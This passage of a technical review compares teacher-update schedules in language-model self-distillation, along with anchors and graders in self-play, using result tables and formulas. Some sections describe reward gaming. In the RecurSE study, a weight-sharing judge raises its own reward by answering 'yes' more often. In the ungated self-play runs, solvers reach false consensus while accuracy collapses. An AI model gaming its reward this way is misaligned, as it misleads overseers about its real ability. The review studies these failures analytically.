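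The untrained policy gave stopping 92.6% without seeing the solution. At these positions, then, the solution lowered the probability by only about two points, and a policy that matched the frozen teacher perfectly would still nearly always stop after a wrong answer. A refreshed teacher can repeat a small push many times. The full results for AIME 2026 show how this developed:

| Step | Stopping, policy | Stopping, teacher | Correction word, policy | Correction word, teacher |
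|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% | 85.6% | 29.1% | 37.2% |
| 20 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| 30 | 68.7% | 68.7% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| 50 | 54.5% | 57.4% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 33.1% | 37.2% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| 200 | 22.8% | 34.9% | 79.9% | 80.8% |

Until around step 30, the teacher was less likely to stop than the policy, and after that it was more likely to stop. This reversal might slow the growth in answer length, although the policy's own stopping probability kept falling. Yin and colleagues did not test this possibility.

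One weakness of the probes as evidence of better guidance is that every recorded answer was wrong in the end, so the corrections that began with "Wait" had all failed. A teacher that gives such words a low probability is therefore not necessarily mistaken. Comparing accuracy after training with different schedules provides stronger evidence.

### What the schedule comparison shows

Appendix D of the paper compares frozen, averaged, periodically copied and per-step teachers on Qwen3-8B. The test set has 120 problems, 30 each from AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 and from a 2025 Harvard–MIT contest, with 12 attempts at each problem. The model answers in its non-thinking mode, which omits the long reasoning that Qwen3 can produce before an answer. Every schedule had one run, and all the runs included the concise-rewrite training described below. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

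| Teacher | Mean lag | Step 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | Mean of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed every step | 0 | 23.54 | 33.75 | 46.67 | 61.32 | 65.97 | 65.14 | 64.58 | 65.2 |
| Moving average, mixing rate 0.7 | 0.4 | 23.06 | 32.71 | 45.69 | 62.78 | 64.17 | 65.35 | 63.75 | 64.4 |
| Moving average, 0.5 | 1 | 24.31 | 31.18 | 46.53 | 63.33 | 64.51 | 62.29 | 64.24 | 63.7 |
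| Moving average, 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.50 | 31.88 | 41.67 | 60.69 | 65.00 | 62.99 | 62.71 | 63.6 |
| Hard refresh, $M=10$ | 4.5 | 24.17 | 31.60 | 43.54 | 60.76 | 63.47 | 62.50 | 62.36 | 62.8 |
| Hard refresh, $M=20$ | 9.5 | 22.99 | 31.94 | 42.57 | 57.57 | 62.43 | 63.13 | 63.26 | 62.9 |
| Hard refresh, $M=30$ | 14.5 | 23.40 | 31.39 | 41.39 | 49.17 | 56.46 | 59.44 | 60.00 | 58.6 |
| Frozen (best checkpoint) | grows | – | – | – | 41.04 | – | – | – | – |

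The mean lags and the last column are calculations from the update rules and the published scores.

Refreshing the teacher helped. The run with $M=30$ followed the same schedule as the frozen run until step 30, when its teacher was first refreshed. By step 50 it scored 49.17%, against 41.04% for the frozen teacher, so a single refresh added about eight points within 20 steps. According to Yin and colleagues, the frozen runs declined after their early gains, so more training would probably not have closed the gap.

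The differences among the refreshed teachers are much smaller. With 1,440 answers per checkpoint, resampling the answers alone gives a standard error of up to 1.3 points for each score and up to 1.8 points for the difference between two scores. The runs with $M=10$, 20 and 30 also varied at step 10, from 22.99% to 24.17%, even though none had yet made a copy that could affect that test.

On that basis, per-step refreshing's 0.62-point lead over the best moving average is indistinguishable from noise, and its 2.5-point lead over $M=10$ is suggestive at most. Only $M=30$ is clearly worse, and it was still improving at step 200.

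The late averages are nevertheless almost exactly in order of lag. If the six teachers with the shortest lags were equally good, their scores would match the order of lag this closely by chance less than 1% of the time. The per-step run has an advantage because its loss weights gave the highest score of any tried with a per-step teacher. Without that run, the chance rises to about 4%. Nine other per-step runs, with different loss weights, scored between 63.40% and 65.56%, a range that includes the best scores of all three moving averages and of $M=10$.

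The appendix also cannot show whether averaging is better than hard copying, because every moving average had a shorter lag than every periodic copy. But it partly fills a gap that Robert and Qader identified a month earlier. They knew of only one comparison of teacher update rules that held the extra information fixed, and that comparison covered only one mixing rate.

### How much of the 35-point gain comes from refreshing

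The paper's main comparison is between OPSD, which reached 30.35%, and the complete method, which reached 65.97%. Part of the difference comes from where the prompt places the solution. OPSD puts it in the user's message, while Dynamic Co-Evolution puts it at the start of the model's own turn, as though the model had already written it.

Yin and colleagues tested three positions with both frozen and refreshed teachers:

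| Position of the solution | Frozen teacher | Refreshed every step | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the model's turn | 41.04% | 65.97% | 24.9 |
| User's message, after the task instruction | 44.24% | 61.74% | 17.5 |
| User's message, before the task instruction | 32.43% | 56.18% | 23.8 |

Refreshing the teacher therefore added between 17.5 and 24.9 points, whatever the layout. Without the concise rewrites, the new layout gave 47.99% with a frozen teacher and 65.76% with a refreshed one, a gain of 17.8 points, which is half the headline figure. On the 4-billion-parameter model, refreshing added about 35 points with or without the rewrites.

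With its thinking mode switched on, the untrained Qwen3-8B already scored 62.08%, using about as many tokens as the trained model. Most of the improvement from the non-thinking score of 19.51% may therefore come from recovering long reasoning that the model could already do. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a teacher in thinking mode improves a policy's non-thinking answers without any solution in its prompt. That exact mechanism does not apply here, because Yin and colleagues kept the teacher in non-thinking mode. Still, their results don't show that the loop would take a model far beyond its existing ability.

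### Longer answers, and training on shorter ones

As the policy learned to check and revise its work, its answers to the test problems grew from 3,922 tokens to about 19,000. Forcing an OPSD model to continue to 16,384 tokens raised its accuracy by less than half a point, so length alone does not explain the gain. The gain still depended on the longer answers. When the researchers cut all answers off at 8,192 tokens, Dynamic Co-Evolution without rewrites scored 24.38%, below OPSD's 29.17%.

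The remedy, Self-Refined Concise Learning, asks the current policy to rewrite each of its own answers as the shortest correct solution, without seeing the reference solution. A program accepts the rewrite if it is shorter than the original, ends naturally, contains no phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", can stand on its own and gives the correct final answer. The policy then trains to reproduce the accepted text. If $L_S$ is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, the complete loss for Qwen3-8B is

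$$L=50{,}000\,L_G+25\,L_S$$

During the main run, the program accepted 2,296 of 3,200 rewrites. They were 84% shorter than the originals, which averaged 1,997 tokens, so the training problems needed far shorter answers than the contest problems in the test.

The effect of the rewrites depended on the size of the model:

| Model and training | Step 30 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 | Tokens at step 200 |
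|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, refreshing only | 45.49% | 64.44% | 64.93% | 65.76% | 64.31% | 19,072 |
| 8B, with rewrites | 46.67% | 61.32% | 65.97% | 65.14% | 64.58% | 18,225 |
| 4B, refreshing only | 54.38% | 60.00% | 56.04% | 55.56% | 49.58% | 24,701 |
| 4B, with rewrites | 53.82% | 57.99% | 60.83% | 60.63% | 61.88% | 17,265 |
| 1.7B, refreshing only | 23.33% | 22.57% | 1.53% | 21.94% | 16.25% | 31,033 |
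| 1.7B, with rewrites | 26.32% | 26.88% | 25.90% | 20.35% | 1.53% | 32,005 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rewrites shortened the answers slightly and left accuracy about the same. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they prevented a ten-point decline. The smallest model collapsed with or without the rewrites, and nearly all its answers approached the limit of about 32,000 tokens.

Training on rewrites without the teacher was harmful. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained only on them scored at most 2.36%, and its answers averaged 1,116 tokens, too short to solve the problems. It collapsed even though every rewrite it learned from had passed the answer check.

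### What could explain the absence of collapse

The solution in the teacher's prompt is an obvious possible explanation for why training did not collapse, because it anchors the teacher, although the teacher sees only its first 512 tokens. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the extra information usually came from the policy's own correct answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used a teacher with the policy's current weights but gave it a majority answer instead of a verified one, and training collapsed within five steps.

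Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they varied the position of the solution but never replaced it with a less reliable one. The 1.7-billion-parameter runs show that a verified solution is not enough to prevent collapse. One of them recovered from 1.53% at step 100 to 21.94% at step 150, although its teacher had by then copied the collapsed policy many times. The solution may have caused the recovery, but this is one run, and its answers remained close to the length limit.

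The answer check affects only the rewrites, and the 8-billion-parameter model stayed stable without them, so that model's stability does not depend on the check. The rewrites did stabilise the 4-billion-parameter model, but it is unclear whether their correctness or their brevity was responsible, because no run accepted short rewrites regardless of their final answers.

Yin and colleagues also compared three losses, each with a per-step teacher and rewrites. Forward KL reached 65.97% and reverse KL 60.42%, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Guo and colleagues used, reached only 17.99%, slightly below the untrained model. For small disagreements, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the forward KL, but the weaker signal doesn't fully explain the gap, since forward KL at a fifth of its weight still reached 65.56%. The choice of loss clearly matters for learning, but it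 is a less convincing explanation of the collapse at $M=1$, because answers under the Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed short in Yin and colleagues' experiment and grew out of control in Guo and colleagues'.

The effect of the learning rate remains untested. All the Qwen3 runs with Dynamic Co-Evolution used $5\times10^{-6}$ and trained low-rank adapters, a limited set of added weights, instead of the whole model. Both choices restrict how far one step can move the policy, and therefore the next teacher. Gemma-4-12B, a model from another family, was stable for 200 steps at half that rate, but the model and the rate both changed, so their effects cannot be separated.

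Run length cannot explain the contrast with the run that failed by step 10, but the stable runs were too short to rule out a later collapse. Two hundred steps cover 3,200 of the 14,717 training problems, less than a quarter of one pass, and the 14-billion-parameter run lasted only 50 steps. Collapse can follow a long period of improvement. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), a policy whose teacher was updated from it after every round reached 80.3% in round 7 but had fallen to 0% by round 10.

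## Four smaller comparisons of frozen, copied and averaged teachers

Four more studies from 2026 compared ways of updating a self-distillation teacher, each as a small part of a project with another aim. Their tasks were reasoning about videos, learning from demonstrations, protecting private information and generating images. All four chose a moving average, with mixing rates from 0.001 to 0.05. Part of that range comes from differences in batch size.

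### What a copy does to the gradient

A refresh changes the gradient even if the policy and its answers stay the same. Let $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ be the teacher's probabilities before and after the copy. With reverse KL, the gradient derived at the start changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{q_{\text{old}}(v)}{q_{\text{new}}(v)}\;\nabla_\theta\log p(v)\right]$$

The jump therefore depends on how much the teacher's log-probabilities for the policy's tokens have changed since the last copy. If the policy's weights move steadily in one direction, copying them every ten steps moves the teacher by ten steps' worth of change at once, while a moving average eventually moves it by about one step's worth at every step. If the weights move back and forth, the average cancels most of the movement, but a copy includes whatever deviation exists when it is made.

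Lin, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *VISD*, compared these rules in a method that limits the jump. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that processes video, to answer questions and to give the time and place of the evidence. A program scores each answer against known answers and annotations, and GRPO turns the scores into an advantage $A$. The teacher is a copy of the policy that also sees the correct answer, the annotated evidence and written feedback from GPT-5.4. It adjusts only how much each token counts:

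$$\hat A_t=A\,\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,m_t\big],\qquad m_t=\operatorname{clip}\big(e^{\operatorname{sign}(A)\,\Delta_t},\,0.8,\,1.2\big)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the policy's, computed over a short list of likely tokens. Tokens with a positive $\Delta_t$ get more credit in a good answer, and tokens with a negative $\Delta_t$ get more blame in a bad one.

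An outdated teacher counteracts the policy's recent changes, here by giving newly favoured tokens less credit in good answers and more blame in bad ones. Copying the current policy into the teacher removes this effect in one step, but clipping and $\lambda$ limit the resulting change in a token's multiplier to at most $0.4\lambda$. Because $\lambda$ falls linearly from 0.5 to zero over 600 steps, this limit is 0.2 at the start and 0.003 at step 590.

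In the table, the reward and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) are averages over the last 100 training steps. V-STAR tests whether a model can identify what happens in a video, when and where. The general score is an average over four other video tests, and Charades-STA tests only whether a model can identify when an event happens.

| Teacher | Mean lag in steps | Reward | Gradient norm | V-STAR | General | Charades-STA |
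|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0 | 2.228 | 3.49 | 32.5 | 46.3 | 31.8 |
| Copy every 10 steps | 4.5 | 2.253 | 11.63 | 31.2 | 44.1 | 43.2 |
| Moving average, mixing rate 0.01 | 99 | 2.318 | 3.58 | 35.1 | 48.0 | 44.6 |

The gradient norm with periodic copying was more than three times as large as with the other teachers. Lin, Lv and colleagues report that the three runs were close while the teacher was active. The run with periodic copies then had a sharp, temporary drop around when the teacher's weight reached zero.

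This timing is evidence that the copies did not directly cause the disturbance. About 60 copies were made while the teacher still had any influence. If each one had disturbed the gradient, spikes should have appeared every ten steps and shrunk as $\lambda$ fell. Lin, Lv and colleagues instead describe one late disturbance, which they link to the teacher's falling weight rather than to any particular copy. By the last 100 steps, the teacher no longer affected the loss, so all three runs used the same training rule. The difference in gradient norm must therefore come from differences between the policies that arose earlier in training.

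An average norm can also hide spikes in the gradient. A hundred steps with a norm of 11.63 each have the same average as 98 steps at 3.5 and two at 410. Averaging the norm separately for each of the ten positions in the refresh cycle would show whether any spikes coincide with copies.

The damage in the copied-teacher run was also selective. On the V-STAR chain that asks when before it asks where, the run's predicted image regions had an 11.2% overlap with the true ones, compared with 23.5% for the current-policy teacher and 26.7% for the moving average. Yet the copied-teacher run was much better than the current-policy run at locating events in time. General instability would not obviously produce this pattern.

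Lin, Lv and colleagues regard the moving average as a stabiliser rather than the main source of their gains, but their scores suggest it mattered at least as much as the written feedback. Removing the feedback lowered the V-STAR score from 35.1 to 33.1, while replacing the moving average with the current policy lowered it to 32.5. Comparing the moving average with the ten-step copy can't show whether smoothness or lag was responsible, because the moving average lagged 22 times as far behind. A hard refresh would need an interval of 199 steps to have the same mean lag as the moving average.

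### Frozen teachers that were stable but weaker

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, compared all three basic options for the teacher: a frozen model, the current policy and a moving average. The video study did not try a frozen teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues wanted to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers a question, and a teacher that also sees an expert's answer supplies the token probabilities.

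Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher gave stable training but consistently worse results. Training diverged when the current policy was the teacher. The moving average was stable and performed best. They present this comparison as training curves, which show the order but not a precise margin. In their main experiments, the moving-average method raised accuracy from 32.1% to 70.2% on science questions and from 42.9% to 70.6% on tool use. Average scores on six general tests fell by at most one point.

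Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the divergence to random fluctuations that the feedback loop amplifies. A simple model shows how averaging could help. Suppose that the policy's weights follow a smooth path plus an independent random error at each step. A current-policy teacher inherits the whole error. In a moving average with mixing rate $a$, the standard deviation of the error shrinks to a fraction

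$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{2-a}}$$

of its original size, which is 7% for $a=0.01$ and 16% for $a=0.05$. Real training errors persist for longer than one step, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

The frozen teacher's weakness is harder to explain. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that it cannot reflect what the policy has learned. On the tool-use task, however, the starting model solved 42% of examples alone and 100% with the expert's answer in its prompt, so updating the teacher could not have made its own final answers more accurate. It may still guide the policy poorly during training, when it has to judge unfamiliar text that the policy wrote rather than solve the task from the beginning. Its older weights also increasingly conflict with what the policy has learned. The frozen teacher in Hübotter and colleagues' very similar method did well, but that comparison lasted only 90 steps.

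*It Takes Two* (2026) measures the difference between a frozen and a moving-average teacher. It trains an assistant with access to a user's personal details to include those that a task requires and withhold the rest. Annotations specify which details to include and which to withhold, and the model itself writes explanations of these decisions for the teachers' prompts.

There are two teachers with the same weights. One sees the reasons for sharing certain details, and the other sees the reasons for withholding the others. If their token probabilities are $q_1$ and $q_2$, the loss is

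$$\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,q_1)+\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,q_2)=D(p\,\|\,q^*)-\log Z,\qquad q^*(v)=\frac{\sqrt{q_1(v)\,q_2(v)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities $q^*(v)$ add up to one. Minimising the loss moves the policy towards $q^*$, which favours tokens that both teachers accept. If one teacher gives a private detail a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.01, its weight before dividing by $Z$ is only 0.063.

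The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 73 test tasks, with five answers to each:

| Teacher | Withheld everything inappropriate | Included everything needed | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.08% | 65.75% | 36.16% |
| Frozen copy | 73.97% | 65.21% | 47.12% |
| Moving average, mixing rate 0.001 | 85.21% | 64.11% | 55.34% |
| Frozen Qwen3-32B | 75.89% | 66.03% | 51.23% |

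The second row is the method without averaging. *It Takes Two* describes that teacher as growing stale as the policy changes, so it presumably kept the starting weights. Updating the teacher raised the share of answers that met both conditions by 8.2 points, and all of the gain came from withholding more. The moving average of a 4-billion-parameter policy also did better than a frozen teacher eight times its size, which suggests that a close match between teacher and policy can help more than a stronger teacher.

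The test has only 73 tasks, so an advantage of 8.2 points corresponds to six tasks. The standard error of each score in the last column ranges from about 2.6 points, if the five answers to a task are independent, to 5.8 points, if they always succeed or fail together. The result is in the same direction as that of Shenfeld and colleagues, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### An image generator whose loss fell as its images got worse

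Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PE-OPSD*, used self-distillation to improve how an image generator responds to short prompts. The policy receives a prompt such as "five bears and a donut", while the teacher receives a long, detailed version written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The training uses no reward or answer key.

The generator turns random noise into an image over several steps. At each step, the network computes a velocity, which specifies how the image should change next. The loss is the squared difference between the policy's velocity and the teacher's at the same point on the policy's path. It replaces the KL divergence used for language models. If both models added the same amount of normally distributed noise to each step, the KL divergence between their steps would be proportional to the squared difference between their velocities.

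They compared four teachers for Z-Image-Turbo, a 6-billion-parameter generator, over 500 steps. The lags and remaining weights in the table follow from the update rules:

| Teacher | Mean lag at step 500 | Initial weights left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 500 | 100% | As good as 0.001 early on, but a lower ceiling |
| Mixing rate 0.001 | 393 | 61% | Best scores |
| Mixing rate 0.01 | 98 | 0.7% | Coherent images, slightly lower scores |
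| Mixing rate 0.1 | 9 | almost none | Obvious artefacts, scores below the untrained model |

The best teacher was nearly frozen. At step 500, its initial weights still made up $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%, of its average. Its lag averaged about 213 steps over the whole run, compared with 250 for the frozen teacher. A small amount of updating was therefore enough to raise the ceiling. The main experiments ran for 1,000 steps, by which point the share of initial weights had fallen to about 37%.

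In another experiment, Lin, Cai and colleagues found that a policy can surpass the frozen model it imitates. They used the related generator Z-Image and a smaller model to expand the prompts. On GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, the untrained generator scored 0.684 with the long prompts. After training on a fixed target, images that this same frozen generator had made from long prompts, the policy scored 0.763 with short prompts. Imitating a frozen model therefore doesn't by itself explain the ceiling in the 500-step comparison, which may instead come from the frozen teacher's growing resistance to changes in the policy.

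At a mixing rate of 0.1, the loss fell quickly while the images deteriorated. Lin, Cai and colleagues conclude that the teacher was too tightly coupled to the policy. The decomposition used earlier for token probabilities suggests how this could happen. For a short prompt $s$ and a long prompt $l$, the difference in velocity is

$$v_\phi(l)-v_\theta(s)=\big[v_\phi(l)-v_\phi(s)\big]+\big[v_\phi(s)-v_\theta(s)\big]$$

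where $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the teacher's and the policy's weights. A teacher that follows the policy closely makes the right bracket small. The loss then approaches zero whenever the network responds to both prompts in the same way. A good policy gets there by drawing from the short prompt what it would have drawn from the long one, but a damaged policy could get there by ignoring the extra details. A frozen teacher rules out the second route, because its response to the long prompt never changes. Measuring how much the long prompt still alters the damaged model's images would test this explanation.

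### The mixing rates on one scale

Some papers give the share of the teacher's weights that each update retains, and others give the share that it takes from the policy. A retained share of 0.999 is a mixing rate of 0.001. For a run of only $T$ steps, if the initial weights count as $T$ steps old, the long-run mean lag of $(1-a)/a$ becomes

$$\frac{1-a}{a}\,\big[1-(1-a)^T\big]$$

The next table applies both formulas to the mixing rates used in the studies. For the video study, the run length is the 600 steps during which the teacher had any influence. For the privacy study, it is 30 passes through 590 examples in batches of two.

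| Study | Mixing rate | Long-run mean lag | Steps | Lag at the end | Initial weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video reasoning | 0.01 | 99 | 600 | 99 | 0.2% |
| Learning from demonstrations | 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 | 99, 49 or 19 | varies by task | – | – |
| Privacy | 0.001 | 999 | 8,850 | 999 | 0.01% |
| Image generation | 0.001 | 999 | 500 | 393 | 61% |
| Hübotter and colleagues | 0.01 | 99 | 90 | 59 | 40% |

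Although the privacy and image studies used the same mixing rate, the image teacher kept most of its initial weights, while the privacy teacher had kept almost none by the end of its run.

### Why steps are a poor unit of lag

A step can cover a few examples or many. Multiplying the long-run lag by the number of prompts in each step puts the studies on a more comparable scale:

| Study | Prompts per step | Long-run lag in prompts | Learning rate |
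|---|---|---|---|
| Video reasoning | 16 | about 1,600 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Learning from demonstrations | 16 to 64 | about 300 to 6,300 | $5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Privacy | 2 | about 2,000 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Image generation | 64 | about 64,000 | $10^{-4}$ |

The mixing rates in the video and privacy studies differ tenfold, but their teachers' lags are nearly equal when measured in prompts. To keep the privacy study's lag in prompts with a batch of 64, an engineer would need to raise the mixing rate from 0.001 to about 0.031. At 0.001, the teacher would lag by 32 times as many prompts.

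The learning rate matters too. All four studies used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. Let $u_t$ be the change in the policy's weights at step $t$. In a long run, the gap between policy and teacher is

$$\theta_t-\phi_t=\sum_{j\ge0}(1-a)^{j+1}\,u_{t-j}$$

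If every change has the same size and direction, the gap equals that change multiplied by the mean lag. If the changes are independent and random, most of them cancel, and the typical gap is only about $1/\sqrt{2a}$ times the size of one change. With $a=0.001$, the gap is 999 times the size of one change in the first case and about 22 times in the second. A teacher can therefore be far behind a policy that moves steadily in one direction but stay close to one that wanders around a point.

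The learning rate may also help explain why a mixing rate of 0.1 ruined the image generator while Yin and colleagues' language model stayed stable at 0.7. Yin and colleagues used a learning rate one twentieth of the image study's. Updating the teacher rapidly is less risky if the policy changes little between updates.

Even distance between weights is an imperfect measure. If its weights had moved steadily at the full learning rate, the image generator that was ruined would have been about 0.0009 per weight ahead of its teacher. The same estimate for the privacy study's run, which succeeded, is about 0.001, although its learning rate fell during training. The two studies trained different networks, and both trained small sets of added weights whose effect on the output varies.

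## Self-play with checks the model cannot change

In self-play, a language model writes its own training tasks and then tries to solve them. An anchor can check the tasks, the answers, or both. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Survive or Collapse*. On Python tasks, a strict check on the tasks kept training stable even when the model graded its own answers, and every run without that check collapsed.

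### A gate for tasks and a reward for answers

Pu and colleagues trained a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in two roles. The proposer writes a short Python function and an input for it, and the solver predicts what the function will print. Each training step has four parts:

1. The proposer writes new tasks.
2. Python runs each program twice. A gate admits the task to the training pool only if both runs succeed and give the same output.
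3. The solver writes 16 answers to each task in a batch from the pool.
4. GRPO updates the weights that both roles share.

The solver gets either a grounded reward or a self-consistency reward. The grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency reward is the fraction of the 16 answers, including the one being scored, that give the same answer. If 12 answers agree, each gets 0.75, while an answer that appears only once gets 0.0625. The self-consistency reward comes from the current policy, like the votes in self-rewarded training, so its evaluator lag is zero.

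The proposer earns more when the solver fails more often. The program measures the solver's success against either Python's output or the output the proposer claimed when it wrote the task. With claimed outputs and the self-consistency reward, the gate is the only check the model cannot change, and it establishes only that a definite answer exists, not what the answer is. Sarr's oracle condition, by contrast, corrected the judge itself.

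The experimenters repeated the runs in a toy language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Its expressions always give a single integer, so no task can have an ambiguous answer. The table shows final accuracy:

| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Real output | Grounded | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
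| Real output | Self-consistency | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Self-consistency | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Grounded | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Grounded | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Self-consistency | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Self-consistency | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, rewarding self-consistency worked almost as well in Python as grading against the real output. With the gate off, the solver soon gave the same wrong answer on every attempt at a Python task. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the self-consistency reward and true accuracy was nearly 1, the maximum.

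The grounded Python runs failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed or side effects, so Python's output was no longer a reliable answer key. In the toy language, where the key stays reliable, the grounded runs stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. The paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without the gate therefore holds for Python but not for the toy language.

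The toy-language test has only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. This makes the gains from 0.53 to around 0.60 uncertain, but the fall to 0.18 is far too large to be due to chance.

### Why a valid task is not always enough

Shafayat and colleagues' policy collapsed when it trained on its own votes on problems from the DAPO collection. Those problems have definite answers, so they should meet the gate's requirement. A gate that checks only validity therefore cannot be enough in every setting.

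Task difficulty may explain the contrast. In Pu and colleagues' loop, tasks must also fall within a difficulty range that suits the solver. Shafayat and colleagues avoided a collapse by keeping only the easiest third of DAPO. On easier tasks, the policy's most common answer is more likely to be correct, so rewarding agreement does less harm. Pu and colleagues did not experimentally separate the effects of the difficulty range and the gate, so how much each contributed to the stability is unknown.

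Without the gate, self-consistency training in Python collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used claimed ones. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that real outputs lead the proposer to write clean tasks, on which the solver most easily reaches a false consensus. But the gate also admits only clean tasks, and it prevented the false consensus. The paradox needs more evidence, because it comes from one pair of Python runs, and in the toy language the proposer with real outputs ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

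### How much leakage the gate tolerated

Pu and colleagues then made the gate admit a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the programs that failed its check. They used claimed outputs and the self-consistency reward, so the gate was still the only check the model could not change.

At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at $\varepsilon=0.20$, then fell to 0.004 at $\varepsilon=0.40$. The problem was visible in the reward gap at a much lower leak rate than in test accuracy. The collapse was not visible in an average over several kinds of test, which was still slightly above its starting value at $\varepsilon=0.40$.

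These leak rates do not carry over directly to other systems, because the share of bad tasks among those admitted depends on how many proposals fail the check as well as on $\varepsilon$. At a leak rate of 0.05, about 31% of newly admitted tasks are bad if nine in ten proposals fail the check, but only 0.6% are bad if one in ten fails.

Another run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05. Its accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. Pu and colleagues conclude that relaxing the gate is harmful even after training has stabilised. However, the run that leaked at the same rate from the start reached 0.668. Either a late leak does more damage than an early one, or accuracy varies by around 0.2 between single runs. Variation of that size would make the exact threshold uncertain, but it would not explain a fall to 0.004.

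A strict gate also did not keep the policy improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and accuracy levelled off once the solver had exhausted the older tasks. *OCNR* and *R-Diverse* describe self-play systems that improve and then get worse, and both attribute the decline to training tasks becoming too similar. This can happen even when an anchor keeps the tasks valid.

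In these experiments, the evaluator always had the policy's latest weights. The results show that an anchor can prevent collapse at zero lag, but not whether a slower-updating evaluator would have helped when the gate was off.

### A collapse under a fixed grader

Performance can also collapse when the evaluator never changes. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models to solve competitive-programming problems, with a fixed program marking each solution right or wrong. In one 200-step run, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200.

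Lin attributes this to over-optimisation. Early training strengthens useful habits the model already has, but further training narrows the policy around the behaviour that earned rewards and overwrites the model's broader programming ability. Penalties that kept the weights close to earlier values did not prevent the collapse.

The main experiments split training into ten blocks of 20 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with a success rate of 11.8% under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and 20.7% under GRPO. GRPO preserved more of the gains from one block to the next, but under both algorithms the success rate fell by about 17 points between the peak of a block and its end.

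Lin also tested a stopping rule. The program saves the best checkpoint in each block and starts the next block from it. If the peak came at step 12, for example, the next block can run for up to 15 steps, three more than it took to reach the peak. With REINFORCE, this rule brought the final success rate to 22.2%, averaged over three runs. With GRPO, it gave 17.0%, because one of three runs collapsed in its last block. The fixed grader makes the rule possible because the program can identify the best checkpoint without relying on the policy's own evaluations.

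In Lin's experiment the reward is the success rate on the training task, so reward and success rate fall together. When Shafayat and colleagues' policy collapsed, its reward rose while accuracy fell. A fall in both suggests a problem in the optimisation but does not rule out a harmful teacher refresh. Guo and colleagues' policy also collapsed with a reward from an answer key, and only their run with a frozen teacher linked that collapse to the later copies.

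### A checker that did better when refreshed

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found benefits from refreshing the evaluator at every step. The policy is a judge that reads an answer and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning and writes yes or no for each criterion. A copy with the same weights, called the checker, grades the judge's work from 0 to 4. That grade is the only reward, and it doesn't use correct labels.

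The checker's output format affected accuracy. In an earlier design, the checker answered yes or no, as the judge did. Because the two roles share weights, training the judge to say yes more often made the checker do the same, which raised the reward. Between steps 10 and 100, the average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.729 to 0.730. When the checker instead gave grades from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy rose from 0.724 to 0.787. The new format removed one way for a bias in the policy to raise its own reward, without adding an anchor or any lag.

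Liu and colleagues compared the refreshed checker with two fixed ones while training Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the scores at the selected checkpoint and at the end of training. The hard criteria come from 100 prompts with human-verified labels. HealthBench measures agreement with doctors, RubricBench tests preferences between two answers, and CheckEval measures correlation with human ratings of summaries.

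| Checker | Checkpoint | Hard criteria | HealthBench | RubricBench | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | start | 60.8% | 82.5% | 76.0% | 0.422 |
| Copy refreshed every step | selected | 73.7% | 85.9% | 79.1% | 0.441 |
| Copy refreshed every step | end | 75.9% | 82.9% | 77.8% | 0.345 |
| Frozen starting model | selected | 62.7% | 85.0% | 76.5% | 0.442 |
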